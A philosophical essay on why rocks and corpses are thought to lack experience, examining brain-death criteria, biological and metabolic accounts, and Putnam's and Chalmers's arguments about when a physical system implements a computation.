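The cooled patient and the corpse both have silent brains, but the patient's brain can start working again. Charpier describes a similar contrast in individual neurons. In rats with a flat EEG from a large dose of a barbiturate, neurons stopped firing on their own but still fired when experimenters injected a current. After the ion gradients collapse, the EEG is also flat, but neurons can't fire at all.

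This capacity is not sufficient for experience, since the cooled patient has it while apparently feeling nothing, but it matters to whether there is still a person who could have experience. The philosopher McMahan, in *Brain Death*, imagines two patients who become unconscious at the same moment. One could still wake up, and the other has permanently lost that ability. An explosion kills the first before he wakes. McMahan argues that the first patient continued to exist until the explosion and the second did not, even though neither felt anything after losing consciousness. He rejects the idea that the first patient's survival until then depends on whether somebody later woke him, because whether a person is alive at a given time should depend on what he is like at that time.

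It is harder to say how much help a brain can receive and still count as having the capacity. Every brain needs oxygen, so a brain that would work again as soon as it got oxygen surely has the capacity. In rats, neurons recovered in about 60% of cases when experimenters restored oxygen 2 to 4 minutes after cutting it off, even though the ion gradients had collapsed. Charpier concludes that nobody can yet identify the point at which recovery becomes impossible.

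In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues extended the possible delay from minutes to hours, at least for individual cells. They removed the brains of slaughtered pigs and, four hours after death, connected them to a machine for six hours. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* compares the machine to a combination of an artificial lung and a dialysis device. The machine pumped a cell-free fluid containing haemoglobin and cell-protecting drugs through the brain's arteries in pulses like a heartbeat. According to *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, fewer cells died, the blood vessels responded normally again and the neurons resumed their metabolism. A small number of neurons that the researchers tested outside the brain showed synaptic activity.

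The brains never regained coordinated electrical activity, and *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* treats its absence as ruling out consciousness. But the fluid contained a drug that dampens neural firing, so the absence doesn't prove that the brains had lost the capacity for such activity. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* reports later experiments in which researchers added a liver to the circuit, delayed the flow by 30 to 240 minutes in some groups, and monitored the cortex's electrical activity. They concluded that the liver helps protect that activity.

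If something counts as having a capacity whenever some future machine could restore it, then an hour-old corpse may well have the capacity for experience. An example that McMahan uses for another purpose helps to resist this conclusion. He imagines taking a watch apart and posting the pieces to different people. While the parts are in the post there is no watch, and so nothing with the capacity to tell the time, even though a watchmaker could put it together again. A corpse that needs rebuilding might similarly lack the capacity for experience until someone rebuilds it. But supplying oxygen, flushing out toxins, repairing membranes and reconnecting synapses are progressively larger interventions, and anyone who uses capacity as a criterion has to choose where support ends and rebuilding begins.

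### The death of an organism and the death of a subject

The meaning of "dead" is also disputed. Since 1968 doctors in many countries have accepted the permanent loss of all brain function as death, even if a ventilator keeps the heart beating. McMahan argues that this definition combines two events. In his view, an organism dies when its parts permanently stop working together to regulate themselves, while a subject of consciousness dies when the capacity for consciousness is permanently lost.

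The two events can happen at different times. After some pregnant women suffered brain death, their bodies carried the fetus until it could be born. On ventilators, these bodies redirected blood to the womb, fed the fetus and adjusted their immune responses to it. McMahan finds it hard to believe that an organism capable of all this is dead. Defenders of the brain-death standard reply that the machine provides the coordination. McMahan answers that the ventilator supplies only the breathing, while the organs regulate one another by exchanging signals. A human embryo three weeks after conception is also alive, though it has no brain. In both cases the organism is alive and, as far as anyone can tell, there is no subject.

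A person might remain conscious after her organism dies if surgeons kept her brain alive outside her body. Robert White, a surgeon, kept the brains of dogs and monkeys alive and working this way. McMahan regards such a brain as a living organ, like a heart on a surgeon's table, and not as an organism.

### Life as a criterion

Being alive is the simplest property that both the rock and the corpse lack. It avoids the problem of mapping, because we can tell that an animal is alive without interpreting its physical states as steps in a program. But many of the woman's cells are still alive an hour after her death, so the criterion has to apply to whole organisms to exclude her body. The table compares life with the other three candidates.

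| Case | Intact brain structure | Brain's electrical activity | Capacity for consciousness | Living organism | Experience, on the common view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake woman | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Woman under ordinary anaesthesia | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Woman cooled until her EEG is flat | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Brain-dead body on a ventilator | no | no | no | yes, according to McMahan | no |
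| Body an hour after death | mostly | no | not with present methods | no | no |
| Bacterium or plant | no brain | no brain | no | yes | usually no |
| Rock | no brain | no brain | no | no | no |

If anaesthetised patients and brain-dead bodies are alive but feel nothing, as is commonly thought, then life is not sufficient for experience. Anyone who thinks it is sufficient has to say that patients under anaesthetic feel something and forget it, and that a body with no working brain feels something too.

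She would also have to include bacteria and plants. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith takes this possibility seriously and calls it biopsychism. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it with those it detected a few seconds earlier. It keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving and tumbles in a random direction if they are getting worse. Godfrey-Smith regards this as a very simple relative of cognition. If experience is just what cognition feels like from the inside, a bacterium might have a trace of it. But he prefers the view that metabolism produces only a subject in a minimal sense, something with boundaries to maintain and states to seek or avoid. On this view, experience also requires richer sensing and acting, which developed gradually as animals evolved.

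If being alive is necessary for experience, then rocks and dead humans lack experience, whether or not being alive is also sufficient. But this condition doesn't determine which living things have experience, so it would be at most one part of a complete criterion.

The evidence that life is necessary for experience is also fairly weak. Godfrey-Smith notes that everything that undisputedly has a mind is alive. But all these things also contain carbon, and we can't tell from the correlation which shared feature matters. White's experiments also suggest that if experience does require life, it may require living tissue rather than a living organism.

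The word "life" doesn't mark a sharp boundary either. Godfrey-Smith treats life as a cluster of activities, including metabolism, reproduction and evolution, and sees no need to decide which combination defines it. McMahan similarly doubts there is any further fact about whether a brain-dead body is alive once we know what its organs are doing. He thinks we should call it alive if that fits best with what we say about the clear cases. But whether a body feels pain surely can't depend on which description fits best, so if life matters to experience, it must be because of some particular process that living things carry out.

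### Why metabolism might matter

Godfrey-Smith suggests that this process is metabolism, the chemical activity by which a cell uses energy to maintain itself. It takes place among molecules suspended in water, which behave quite unlike the parts of a familiar machine. Water molecules strike each large molecule trillions of times a second, with far more force than the cell's own parts can exert. The cell works by slightly biasing this random motion so that useful results occur on average.

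Godfrey-Smith argues that this activity can't be separated neatly from the brain's information processing. Small molecules such as nitric oxide drift through brain tissue and alter the connections between neurons, and blood vessels also release and absorb them. A neuron also changes each time it fires, so it responds differently to the same stimulus later. Engineers design computer chips to avoid such changes. So he thinks that the organisation would not stay the same in Chalmers's replacement cases, and that the patient's behaviour would gradually change too.

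Godfrey-Smith accepts that experience depends on function rather than on living material as such, but he thinks the relevant functions are much finer than functionalists usually assume, and that ordinary computers lack them. He concludes only that we have no reason to expect a computer to have experience like a human's. The argument would be stronger if he could show which of these fine details experience depends on, since neurons differ from chips in many ways and many of those differences might not matter. He also allows that engineers might one day build something with living activity, though by a different route from present-day computing.

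In *Being You*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth connects experience with life by arguing that the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives, including signals from the heart and other organs. The most basic purpose of these predictions is to keep the body's internal state within survivable limits, and Seth thinks our feelings of being a living body arise from this regulation. This would explain why a corpse, which no longer regulates anything, feels nothing. It explains less well why the regulation should require life, because a machine can also predict and control its own temperature and battery charge. To rule out experience in such a machine, Seth needs a further claim, such as Godfrey-Smith's, that living things regulate themselves in a way that machines don't.

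### Stating the biological link

Saad (2024, *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*) looks for a claim linking experience to biology that would settle whether a non-living machine could be conscious. He argues that philosophers rarely state such a claim and that most of the familiar ones leave the question open.

Finding a brain state that occurs in people exactly when they are conscious wouldn't rule out experience in machines, just as findings about the human cortex don't show that everything with experience needs a cortex. The claim that every experience is identical to a biological state would rule it out, but that claim is stronger than necessary. A dualist can deny it and still think that only living brains have experience.

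Saad also considers the claim that, for every experience, some biological state is enough to produce it. This covers the dualist but leaves out people who think biology supplies only part of what experience requires. For example, someone might hold that seeing red depends on both a brain state and a relation to a red object. Someone else might hold that experience depends on a functional state that, by natural law, only a living brain can produce. Both can deny, for biological reasons, that machines are conscious. Saying only that the material matters doesn't help either, because the required material might turn out to be silicon.

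Saad's own proposal is the biological requirement, according to which the laws of nature allow only things with biological states to have experience. Biological states would then be necessary for experience but may not be sufficient. Saad argues that the debate about machines should focus on this requirement, but he doesn't argue that it is true.

Requiring biological states for experience excludes the rock, which has none, but does less to distinguish the woman from her corpse. An hour after death, her body still contains living cells, which are surely in biological states. To exclude the corpse as well, a theorist has to say which biological states experience requires, and so has to choose again between metabolism, brain activity and the other candidates.

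### Mortal computation

Godfrey-Smith and Seth both give reasons to doubt that experience belongs to ordinary computations. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, tries to reach a similar conclusion from computational functionalism itself, using the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's distinction between ordinary and mortal computation. One can copy an ordinary program to a new machine, so it survives when the old one breaks. A system that performs mortal computation learns by exploiting the peculiarities of a single piece of hardware, such as unknown variations in its wiring. What it learns is useless on any other device, so the computation "dies with the hardware".

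Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it is a combination of simpler computations from some reference set, such as the instructions built into a processor. He infers that any system that can carry out an immortal computation can also carry out everything in its reference set. All other computations are mortal. The main argument then has four steps:

1. If computational functionalism is true, there is some computation *c* that every system capable of feeling pain can carry out.
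2. Some animals can feel pain but can't run programs, because they can't carry out any processor's instructions.
3. If *c* were a program, it would be immortal, so these animals would be able to carry out the instructions in its reference set.
4. They can't, so *c* is not a program.

Programmers can write a program for anything a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do, so Kleiner concludes that *c* is not a Turing computation either. Since he takes all immortal computations to be Turing computations, *c* must be mortal.

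The third step looks vulnerable. The push-button lamp's two-state automaton can be written as a program even though the lamp itself can't be programmed, so the same reasoning would show that what the lamp computes is not a program. Kleiner could reply that the lamp and a laptop running the program carry out different computations, because only the laptop builds its steps out of processor instructions. But a functionalist could then say that experience depends on the automaton, which the lamp and the laptop share. The proof doesn't rule out an animal and a computer sharing an automaton in the same way.

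Kleiner thinks his result gives an initial reason to doubt that current AI systems are conscious, but he allows that an immortal computation might be able to realise a mortal one. He also leaves open whether mortal computation goes beyond what any Turing machine can do or is just a Turing computation whose details no outside programmer knows. The second possibility doesn't fit his proof, which treats every Turing computation as immortal.

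If the argument could be repaired, experience would still be a property of computations, as step 7 of the original inference says, but step 6 would be false, because the computation could not be separated from the material that carries it out. Life would not be necessary, since Hinton was describing artificial devices. The result would not exclude the rock either, because it establishes only what kind of computation experience is not, and neither a rock nor an animal can run programs. Whether the rock carries out *c* depends on what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

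## The proof that a rock implements every automaton

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam proved that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs. The proof uses the same free choice of mapping as the example of the rock's four temperatures. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, so the theorem covers both rocks and corpses.

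### The rock from 12:00 to 12:07

The proof starts from Putnam's principle of noncyclical behaviour, a physical assumption that an ordinary object is never in the same maximal state twice. An object's maximal state is its total physical state at a given moment. Putnam argues that states don't repeat because light and gravity reach every such object from something that changes steadily, like a clock. A rock on a hillside looks the same at noon and a minute later, but the Sun has moved a little and its effect on the rock's atoms has changed. Chalmers points out that influences from several sources might cancel out and let a state recur. He accepts the principle anyway, because the result would be striking even if it covered only objects whose states don't recur.

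Putnam considers an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, divided into seven one-minute intervals. He defines state *s*₁ as the set of maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01, and defines *s*₂ to *s*₇ in the same way for the other six minutes. Since no maximal state recurs, these sets don't overlap. The rock is therefore in exactly one of the seven states at any moment, and it goes through them in order.

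He then chooses the automaton that alternates between A and B, which has to run ABABABA if it starts in A. To find this sequence in the rock, he groups the seven interval states into two larger ones:

- *a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇
- *b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

The mapping assigns *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock is in *s*₁ and therefore in *a* during the first minute, in *s*₂ and therefore in *b* during the second, and so on. It goes through *abababa*, which the mapping turns into ABABABA. The proof needs the assumption about maximal states because if the rock were in exactly the same condition at 12:00:30 and at 12:01:30, the mapping would have to assign that condition to both A and B.

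The same method works for any automaton without inputs, because it has only one possible future from each starting state. We can work out on paper which state it would be in at each step and group the rock's interval states to match, without changing what the rock does. If C leads to D, D leads to E, and E leads back to itself, we assign *s*₁ to C, *s*₂ to D, and the other five to E. For a run of a million steps, we divide the seven minutes into a million intervals of less than half a millisecond each.

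Many people first object that *a* and *b* are arbitrary lists of conditions, not real states of the rock. Sprevak (2012) notes in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that legitimate physical states also cover many unconnected conditions. A rock can have the same electric charge or thermal energy in countless ways, and a computer can store the same information as signals in different places. Chalmers also sets this objection aside. He doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could rule out *a* and *b*, and thinks the distinction would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change with time. The clock times only help to pick out which conditions belong to *s*₁, and a rock in any of those conditions is in *s*₁ whatever the time.

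Putnam's argument therefore depends on the assumption that implementation requires only a suitable mapping. *Computation in Context* (2024) calls this view the simple mapping account. The account is clear and covers many kinds of computation, but most philosophers reject it, largely because of arguments like Putnam's.

### Walls, buckets and popcorn

Other versions of the argument are less formal. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir traces the idea to Ian Hinckfuss, who in the 1970s described a bucket of water in the sun. If its states were sorted in a suitable way, the water would have the functional organisation of a human being.

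John Searle gave the best-known informal version of the argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He claimed that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would implement every program, including any that a brain runs. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, so the claim is less outlandish than it sounds. But as Sprevak points out, a sceptic could still ask Searle to show that the pattern exists. Putnam's proof does this by constructing the mapping, and it applies to small objects as well as large ones.

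*Against Functionalism* (Johnson, 2017) uses a bag of popcorn to raise a moral question. When someone shakes the bag, she has simulated a person in agony under one interpretation of the popcorn's movements, but not under others. If suffering depends on computation, there should be an answer to whether she has caused any, but it isn't clear how a functionalist could find it.

Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, replies that the computing in these examples takes place outside the object. Whoever draws up the mapping must first run the program, or otherwise work out what it would do, and then attach the results to the object. He argues that a list of consecutive integers would work equally well, with each integer standing for one step of the program, and nobody thinks that a list of integers computes anything.

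The comparison with integers shows that Putnam uses the rock only as a series of different states in a fixed order. This doesn't refute his argument, because the simple mapping account requires only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone has to write it down. Some readers of Manheim's essay made a similar point about the popcorn. They argued that a brain can be conscious without anyone drawing up a mapping, so a functionalist can't demand one in the other cases. Manheim also argues that matching arbitrary programs to integers would require a way to tell whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible in general. This doesn't affect Putnam's argument, which requires only a limited number of steps of a finite automaton, and anyone can work those out.

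### Three claims that conflict

Suppose that implementing some automaton without inputs is sufficient for experience. Then by Putnam's theorem every ordinary object has experience, including the rock and the woman's body an hour after her death. Her body is cooling and its chemistry is changing, so its maximal states are no more likely to recur than the rock's. Experience would therefore be a trivial property, at least among ordinary objects.

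The result is also much stranger than ordinary panpsychism. A panpsychist might ascribe a faint, simple experience to the rock or its particles. Under Putnam's theorem, the rock would have every experience that any such automaton can produce. If one automaton is sufficient for the woman's headache and another for her neighbour's pleasure in a piece of music, the rock has both experiences at noon.

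So these three claims can't all be true: (1) rocks and corpses lack experience, (2) carrying out the right computation is sufficient for experience, and (3) an object carries out a computation whenever some mapping matches its actual states to the computation's steps. The seven-step argument from rocks and corpses to a property of computations relies on the first claim and ends with something close to the second, so anyone who accepts it has to reject the third.

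Putnam rejected the second claim. He took his theorem to show that computational functionalism can't be the foundation of a theory of mind. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation, such as one that includes causal relations between a program's states, could probably block the general result. But he believed a deeper problem would remain, because physical states count as computational only when an observer assigns them that role. Chalmers rejects the third claim. He argues that, once we define implementation properly, whether a system implements a particular automaton is an objective question, and that Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't implement WordStar. An observer can still choose which of a brain's many automata to describe, but that choice doesn't affect whether each description is true.

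### What the rock would have done

According to Chalmers, the simple mapping account goes wrong by considering only what the system actually does. Sprevak gives the example of a machine that adds. The machine must have given the right answer to every sum that anyone entered, and it must also be true that it would have given the right answer to other sums. Chalmers makes a similar demand of every change of state. If physical state *p* corresponds to A, and A leads to B, then it must be true that if the system were in *p*, however it got there, it would go on to a state that corresponds to B. He calls a statement of this kind a strong conditional.

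The rock fails this test even for the changes it goes through, because nothing in Putnam's construction makes the change from *a* to *b* reliable. With one extra photon, or a temperature a trillionth of a degree higher, the rock might have gone from *a* into a condition that belongs to neither set. The rock is open to outside influences, and Putnam himself relies on this to show that its states don't recur.

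Putnam tried to show that *a* causes *b*. He imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in *a* at a certain moment and knows the conditions at its boundary. From this the being can work out the rock's exact maximal state. Using the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later times, it can then work out everything the rock does next. Chalmers objects that the being may not use the later boundary conditions, because *a* should lead to *b* without information about what will strike the rock during the following minute. If we specify everything that will affect the rock, only one outcome is possible, but that is true of any object and any sequence of states.

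The proof's other failure is that it ignores states the rock never reaches. Suppose we add a third state to Putnam's automaton, so that A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. A run that starts in A is still ABABABA. Putnam's method assigns each of the rock's seven interval states to A or B, and none to C. But an automaton consists of all its rules, including those that a particular run doesn't use. Chalmers credits Joseph O'Rourke with observing that Putnam has reproduced only a trace of the automaton, the record of one run. Any system that implements the automaton and starts in A will produce this trace, but so can systems that don't implement it.

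Chalmers therefore strengthens the definition in two ways. The mapping must assign at least one physical state to every state of the automaton. And for every rule P → Q, if the system is in a physical state that corresponds to P, this must cause it to enter one that corresponds to Q. This "if" must be a strong conditional. On the weaker reading used in elementary logic, "if the rock is in *c*, it goes into *a*" is true whenever the rock is never in *c*, so the rules for unvisited states would not restrict the rock.

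Putnam had considered an objection of this kind. On the philosopher David Lewis's theory of causation, *a* causes *b* only if *b* would not have occurred without *a*. Whether that is so depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and Putnam thought that similarity between worlds was even vaguer than the notion he was trying to explain. Chalmers answers that his condition requires *a* to lead to *b* in all situations, or perhaps in most, whether or not they resemble the actual one. He compares this with gravity, which wouldn't be a law if bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual surroundings.

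### A clock and a dial

In the same paper that sets out the stronger definition, Chalmers shows that a slightly modified version of Putnam's theorem still holds under it. Many philosophers thought at the time that conditions of this kind refuted Putnam, and Sprevak notes that Chalmers himself at first presented them as doing "all the work".

In the modified theorem, Chalmers proves that every system with two simple parts, a clock and a dial, implements every automaton without inputs, even on the stronger definition. A clock is a part that goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that stays in whichever of several states it is put in.

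We can write the system's state as [*i*, *j*], where *i* is the clock's reading and *j* is the dial's setting. Because the clock advances reliably and the dial stays where it is, [1, 1] is always followed by [2, 1], then [3, 1], and so on. If the dial had been at 2, then [1, 2] would have been followed by [2, 2] and [3, 2]. For the automaton in which A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A, the mapping works as follows:

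| Clock reading | Dial at 1 (the actual run) | Dial at 2 (never happens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | B | A |
| 5 | A | B |
| 6 | B | A |
| 7 | A | B |

The first column of letters reproduces Putnam's run. The run doesn't include C, so we start the second column with C and continue by the automaton's rules. Then we group the pairs by letter. Seven correspond to A, six to B, and one, [1, 2], to C. From any pair above the last row, the clock takes the system to the pair below, whose letter is always the one the rules require. This is true even in the second column, where the system never goes, because the clock would have advanced in the same way with the dial at 2. If the run missed more of the automaton's states, we would use more dial settings.

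The last row needs another clock reading, since [7, 1] corresponds to A and must lead to a state that corresponds to B. Chalmers therefore assumes a clock that never runs out of new states, and he thinks most systems that change continuously probably contain one.

A rock very likely has both parts. Chalmers suggests that its clock might be some reliable pattern of radioactive decay, and that marks on its surface could serve as a dial. Sprevak remarks that any object lacking them could acquire them if someone put a wristwatch inside it. So the woman's body would implement every automaton that has no inputs if she was wearing her watch when she died. It would be absurd to suppose that the watch could determine whether her body has experience.

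Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong kind of computation for describing a mind. Each of their states has only one successor, so from any starting point they follow a single path that ends in a loop. In the example, C leads into the loop between A and B, and the automaton has no other structure. What people do next, however, depends on what happens to them. Chalmers compares a system with only one possible path to a wind-up toy, or to a videotape of his life, which could go through the same series of states as he does without thinking. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has questioned whether responses that a system never needs to make could affect what it experiences, but Chalmers needs such responses to distinguish a mind from a recording.

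### Automata with inputs

When an automaton has inputs and outputs, each of its rules takes the form (I, S) → (S′, O). If the automaton is in state S and receives input I, it enters state S′ and produces output O. To implement it, a system must follow every such rule, including those for inputs it never receives.

Putnam accepted that his theorem doesn't fully extend to these automata, because inputs and outputs have to be of roughly the right kind, so we can't map them as freely as we map internal states. He instead made the more limited claim that any system with the right pattern of inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it. This would be a problem for functionalism, which most of its supporters adopted as an improvement on behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. If everything that behaves as though it had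 a certain internal organisation does have it, the two views are equivalent.

A clock and a dial don't help establish this claim. For the push-button lamp, we could assign clock reading 1 to *off*. Reading 2 must then correspond to *on* if someone pressed the button and to *off* if nobody did. But the clock moves to reading 2 in either case, and one physical state can't correspond to both.

Chalmers shows that a different component, an input memory, solves the problem by entering a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. One example is a strip of paper on which a machine prints P for each press and N for each step without one. We assign a strip to *on* if it has an odd number of Ps and to *off* otherwise. The strips P, PN and NP correspond to *on*, while the blank strip, N and PP correspond to *off*. Whatever is already on the strip, adding a P changes the state it corresponds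 to and adding an N doesn't. So the strip satisfies all four of the lamp's rules, including those for inputs that never occur. After *n* steps there are 2ⁿ possible strips, one for each sequence of inputs, so the mapping never has to assign the same strip to two states.

The strip works the same way for any automaton. A system with an input memory, and a dial to cover states that no sequence of inputs would reach, implements every automaton that has the same relation between inputs and outputs as the system itself.

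Chalmers illustrates this with two machines that always output zero. One does nothing else. The other calculates whether an input number is prime, but outputs zero during the calculation and at the end, whatever the answer. If we give the first machine a dial and a strip of paper to record its inputs, it also implements the second machine's automaton, even though it never divides any numbers and we would naturally say that only the second machine tests for primes. When the number 7 arrives, we assign the strip that reads "7" to the start of the calculation, the strip that reads "7, blank" to the next step, and so on. Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

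The same reasoning applies to people. If a person carries a dial in her pocket and a video camera to record what reaches her, she implements every automaton that fits her behaviour. If experience depends on which of these automata a person implements, then any two people who carry this equipment and behave alike have the same experiences. Requiring the equipment does not seem to help the functionalist.

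Another argument, which doesn't involve recording anything, also brings functionalism close to behaviourism. According to a theorem in computer science, any two finite automata with the same relation between inputs and outputs implement a common simpler automaton with that relation. For the two machines that output only zero, this simpler automaton has a single state. If a system's mind depends only on the simpler automaton whenever that automaton is enough to produce the system's behaviour, then systems that behave alike have the same mind. Chalmers says that functionalists who want to avoid this conclusion must either reject the assumption about simpler automata or stop using finite-state automata as the basis for minds.

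Ned Block's giant lookup table, which lists every possible series of inputs with the right output beside each, illustrates the problem. With ten possible inputs at each step, it needs 10²⁰ entries for series of 20 steps alone. A machine using the table would keep track of its place and read out the answer without reasoning. But its place in the table records its inputs, so by Chalmers's argument the machine may implement every automaton with the same behaviour, including one that describes a person. He is slightly unsure, because any table in our world is finite and the rules fail when it runs out. But human lives are finite too, and he finds it troubling that even an infinite lookup table would be as conscious as a person.

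These results are less damaging to the common view of rocks and corpses than Putnam's original theorem, since neither a rock nor a corpse behaves like a conversing woman. How firmly this excludes them depends on what counts as an input or output. Sprevak distinguishes two readings. If inputs and outputs must be of a particular physical type, such as key presses and printed text, then a brick wall doesn't implement a word processor. If they need only correspond to the automaton's inputs and outputs under some mapping, Putnam's method works again, because we can treat a thin layer at the wall's surface as the place where inputs and outputs occur and group its changing states however we like.

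Requiring inputs and outputs of a particular physical type raises a problem about people who are blind, deaf and completely paralysed, since they seem to have minds without any inputs or outputs. Chalmers answers by moving the system's boundary inwards, so that stimulations of the optic nerve or the visual cortex count as inputs. These patients don't receive such inputs, but they would respond if they did. This is plausible, but it makes the criterion depend on where the boundary is drawn. Once events inside the head can count as inputs, a theorist needs a reason not to count events inside a rock.

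### Automata with independent parts

Chalmers thinks that finite-state automata cause these problems because their states have no internal structure. State A is just different from state B, so any physical condition can play its part. Brains and computers have states made up of many smaller states, such as the activity of each neuron or the contents of each location in memory. He therefore introduces combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists:

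[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]

Each item in the list describes one part of the automaton and can take a finite number of values. The rules determine the next value of each part from the present values of all the parts and any inputs, though in practice each part often depends on only a few others. If there are *n* parts with *k* possible values each, the automaton has *k*ⁿ states.

To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region of space for each item in the list, and the physical states of each region must map to that item's values. For every possible combination of values and inputs, if the system were in the corresponding physical states, this would cause it to enter the states and produce the outputs that the rules require.

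Even an automaton with two parts is hard to find in a rock. Suppose that each part can be 0 or 1 and that the parts exchange values at every step. Then [0, 1] becomes [1, 0] and changes back, while [0, 0] and [1, 1] stay the same. We might choose the left half of the rock as the first part and the right half as the second. Over three intervals, the left half goes through the states *l*₁, *l*₂ and *l*₃, and the right half goes through *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃. If we map *l*₁, *l*₃ and *r*₂ to 0, and *l*₂, *r*₁ and *r*₃ to 1, the rock's history matches the sequence [0, 1], [1, 0], [0, 1].

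But the definition also covers combinations that never occurred. If the left half had been in *l*₁ while the right half was in *r*₂, the rock's state would have corresponded to [0, 0], and its next state should have too. If each half instead continued through its own series, the next states would be *l*₂ and *r*₃, which correspond to [1, 1], which violates the rule.

Choosing a different mapping doesn't help. The left half's next value has to depend on the right half's present value, but the left half goes from *l*₁ to *l*₂ whatever the right half is doing. Adding a clock, a dial or a record of inputs to each half fails for the same reason.

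The two halves of a real rock influence each other slightly, for example by exchanging heat, so a rock may implement some simple automata of this kind. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement an automaton with two states. Automata with many parts are much harder to implement. An automaton with 20 parts that can each take two values has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of values. The seven intervals in Putnam's construction cover at most seven of these combinations, and the rock would have to behave correctly in all the others.

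Chalmers also finds a counterexample to his own definition. In this system, every part records the complete states of all the parts at each step, so each part responds to all the others. With three parts, each record triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original length, and the system soon becomes larger than the known universe. He thinks such a system shouldn't count as implementing the automaton and admits that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it, but no rock could work like this.

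Without the requirement that each part have its own region, we could use any mapping from states of the whole rock to complete lists of part states, such as [0, 1], and say that the first part "is 0" whenever the whole rock is in a state mapped to a list that begins with 0. The parts would then exist only in the mapping, and combinatorial-state automata would be as easy to implement as ordinary ones. Chalmers calls the requirement somewhat arbitrary and leaves open whether a weaker one would be enough. Shagrir thinks Chalmers's account, perhaps with some changes, avoids the worst of the triviality results, but Sprevak argues that it doesn't block them.

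This kind of automaton also gives Chalmers a better answer about the paralysed patient. Her brain can implement a complex automaton even if we ignore inputs and outputs, because each neuron would still respond differently if other neurons were in different states. A functionalist who uses such automata doesn't have to decide which events in her head count as inputs.

The corpse is a closer test than the rock, because an hour after death it still has nearly all the right parts in the right places. Suppose that each part of the automaton is a neuron, with the values *firing* and *silent*. When the woman was awake, whether a neuron fired next depended on which of the neurons connected to it were firing. Her dead neurons are still connected, but they have lost the ion gradients they need to fire, so these dependencies are gone. Other differences between the dead cells, such as small differences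 in their chemistry, could be used to stand for *firing* and *silent*, but they would implement the automaton only if they affected one another across billions of cells in the same pattern as the living neurons' activity, and there is no reason to expect that they do.

Dreamless sleep is harder to classify. A sleeping woman's neurons still respond to one another, so her brain may implement much the same automaton as when she is awake. If she has no experience while she sleeps, a functionalist can't say that implementing the automaton is sufficient for experience. He also has to specify which states the automaton must be in.

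## Rules for what counts as carrying out a computation

Chalmers requires each part of an automaton to correspond to a separate region of space, which keeps the rock from implementing complex automata. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several other restrictions on mappings, and almost any of them defeats Putnam's original construction. It is harder to find a restriction that also yields sensible results for computers and brains and doesn't depend on the judgment of whoever applies it.

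### Separate physical parts

Under Chalmers's rule, neither the rock nor the corpse seems to implement the woman's automaton. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, objects to the automata themselves. Chalmers lets each part's next value depend in any way on the present values of all the parts, so an automaton's parts could hold the digits of a number and, one step later, the digits of its prime factors. Such automata can perform any computation in a single step. Brown adds that without further restrictions they can even "compute" the uncomputable. For example, no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but an automaton with infinitely many parts could have rules that list the answers.

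No physical object could follow an infinite list, so this doesn't make the rock count as carrying out the computation. But a description of this kind can hide how the computation is done. One automaton might find the factors in a single step and another by thousands of trial divisions. Brown concludes that these automata don't represent algorithms clearly. If experience depends on how a brain gets from one state to another, a functionalist also has to say which steps are elementary.

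Brown also suggests that finite automata of this kind have trivial implementations when they have no inputs, much like the ones Chalmers introduced them to avoid. Chalmers's answer about the completely paralysed patient was that her brain implements a complex automaton even if we ignore inputs and outputs. That answer is much weaker if many things unlike brains implement the same automaton. His definition still excludes the rock, because it requires regions that respond to one another. But his own example of a system in which every part keeps a record of all the others shows that this requirement isn't enough.

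The rule also leaves open how to divide a system into regions. A laptop often moves data in its memory while a program runs, so the value of a variable *x* may change location. On a strict reading, no single region corresponds to *x*, so the laptop doesn't implement the program it is running. If the region may move, the rule has to specify which movements are allowed, because a mapping that could pick any region at any step would have much of the freedom that Putnam used.

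### Natural physical states

Another rule allows only natural physical states to correspond to the states of an automaton. This rule excludes Putnam's mappings for both the rock and the corpse, because the conditions he grouped into state *a* have little else in common.

Chalmers doubted that anyone could objectively distinguish natural physical states from unnatural ones. The difficulty is clear in computers, where the same digit may be a voltage in a memory chip, a magnetised patch on a disk or a flash of light in a cable. A physicist who didn't know about the computer would have no reason to group these together. If we call the group natural because the computer treats its members alike, we are using the computation to decide which states are natural, when we were supposed to use the natural states to decide which computations are present.

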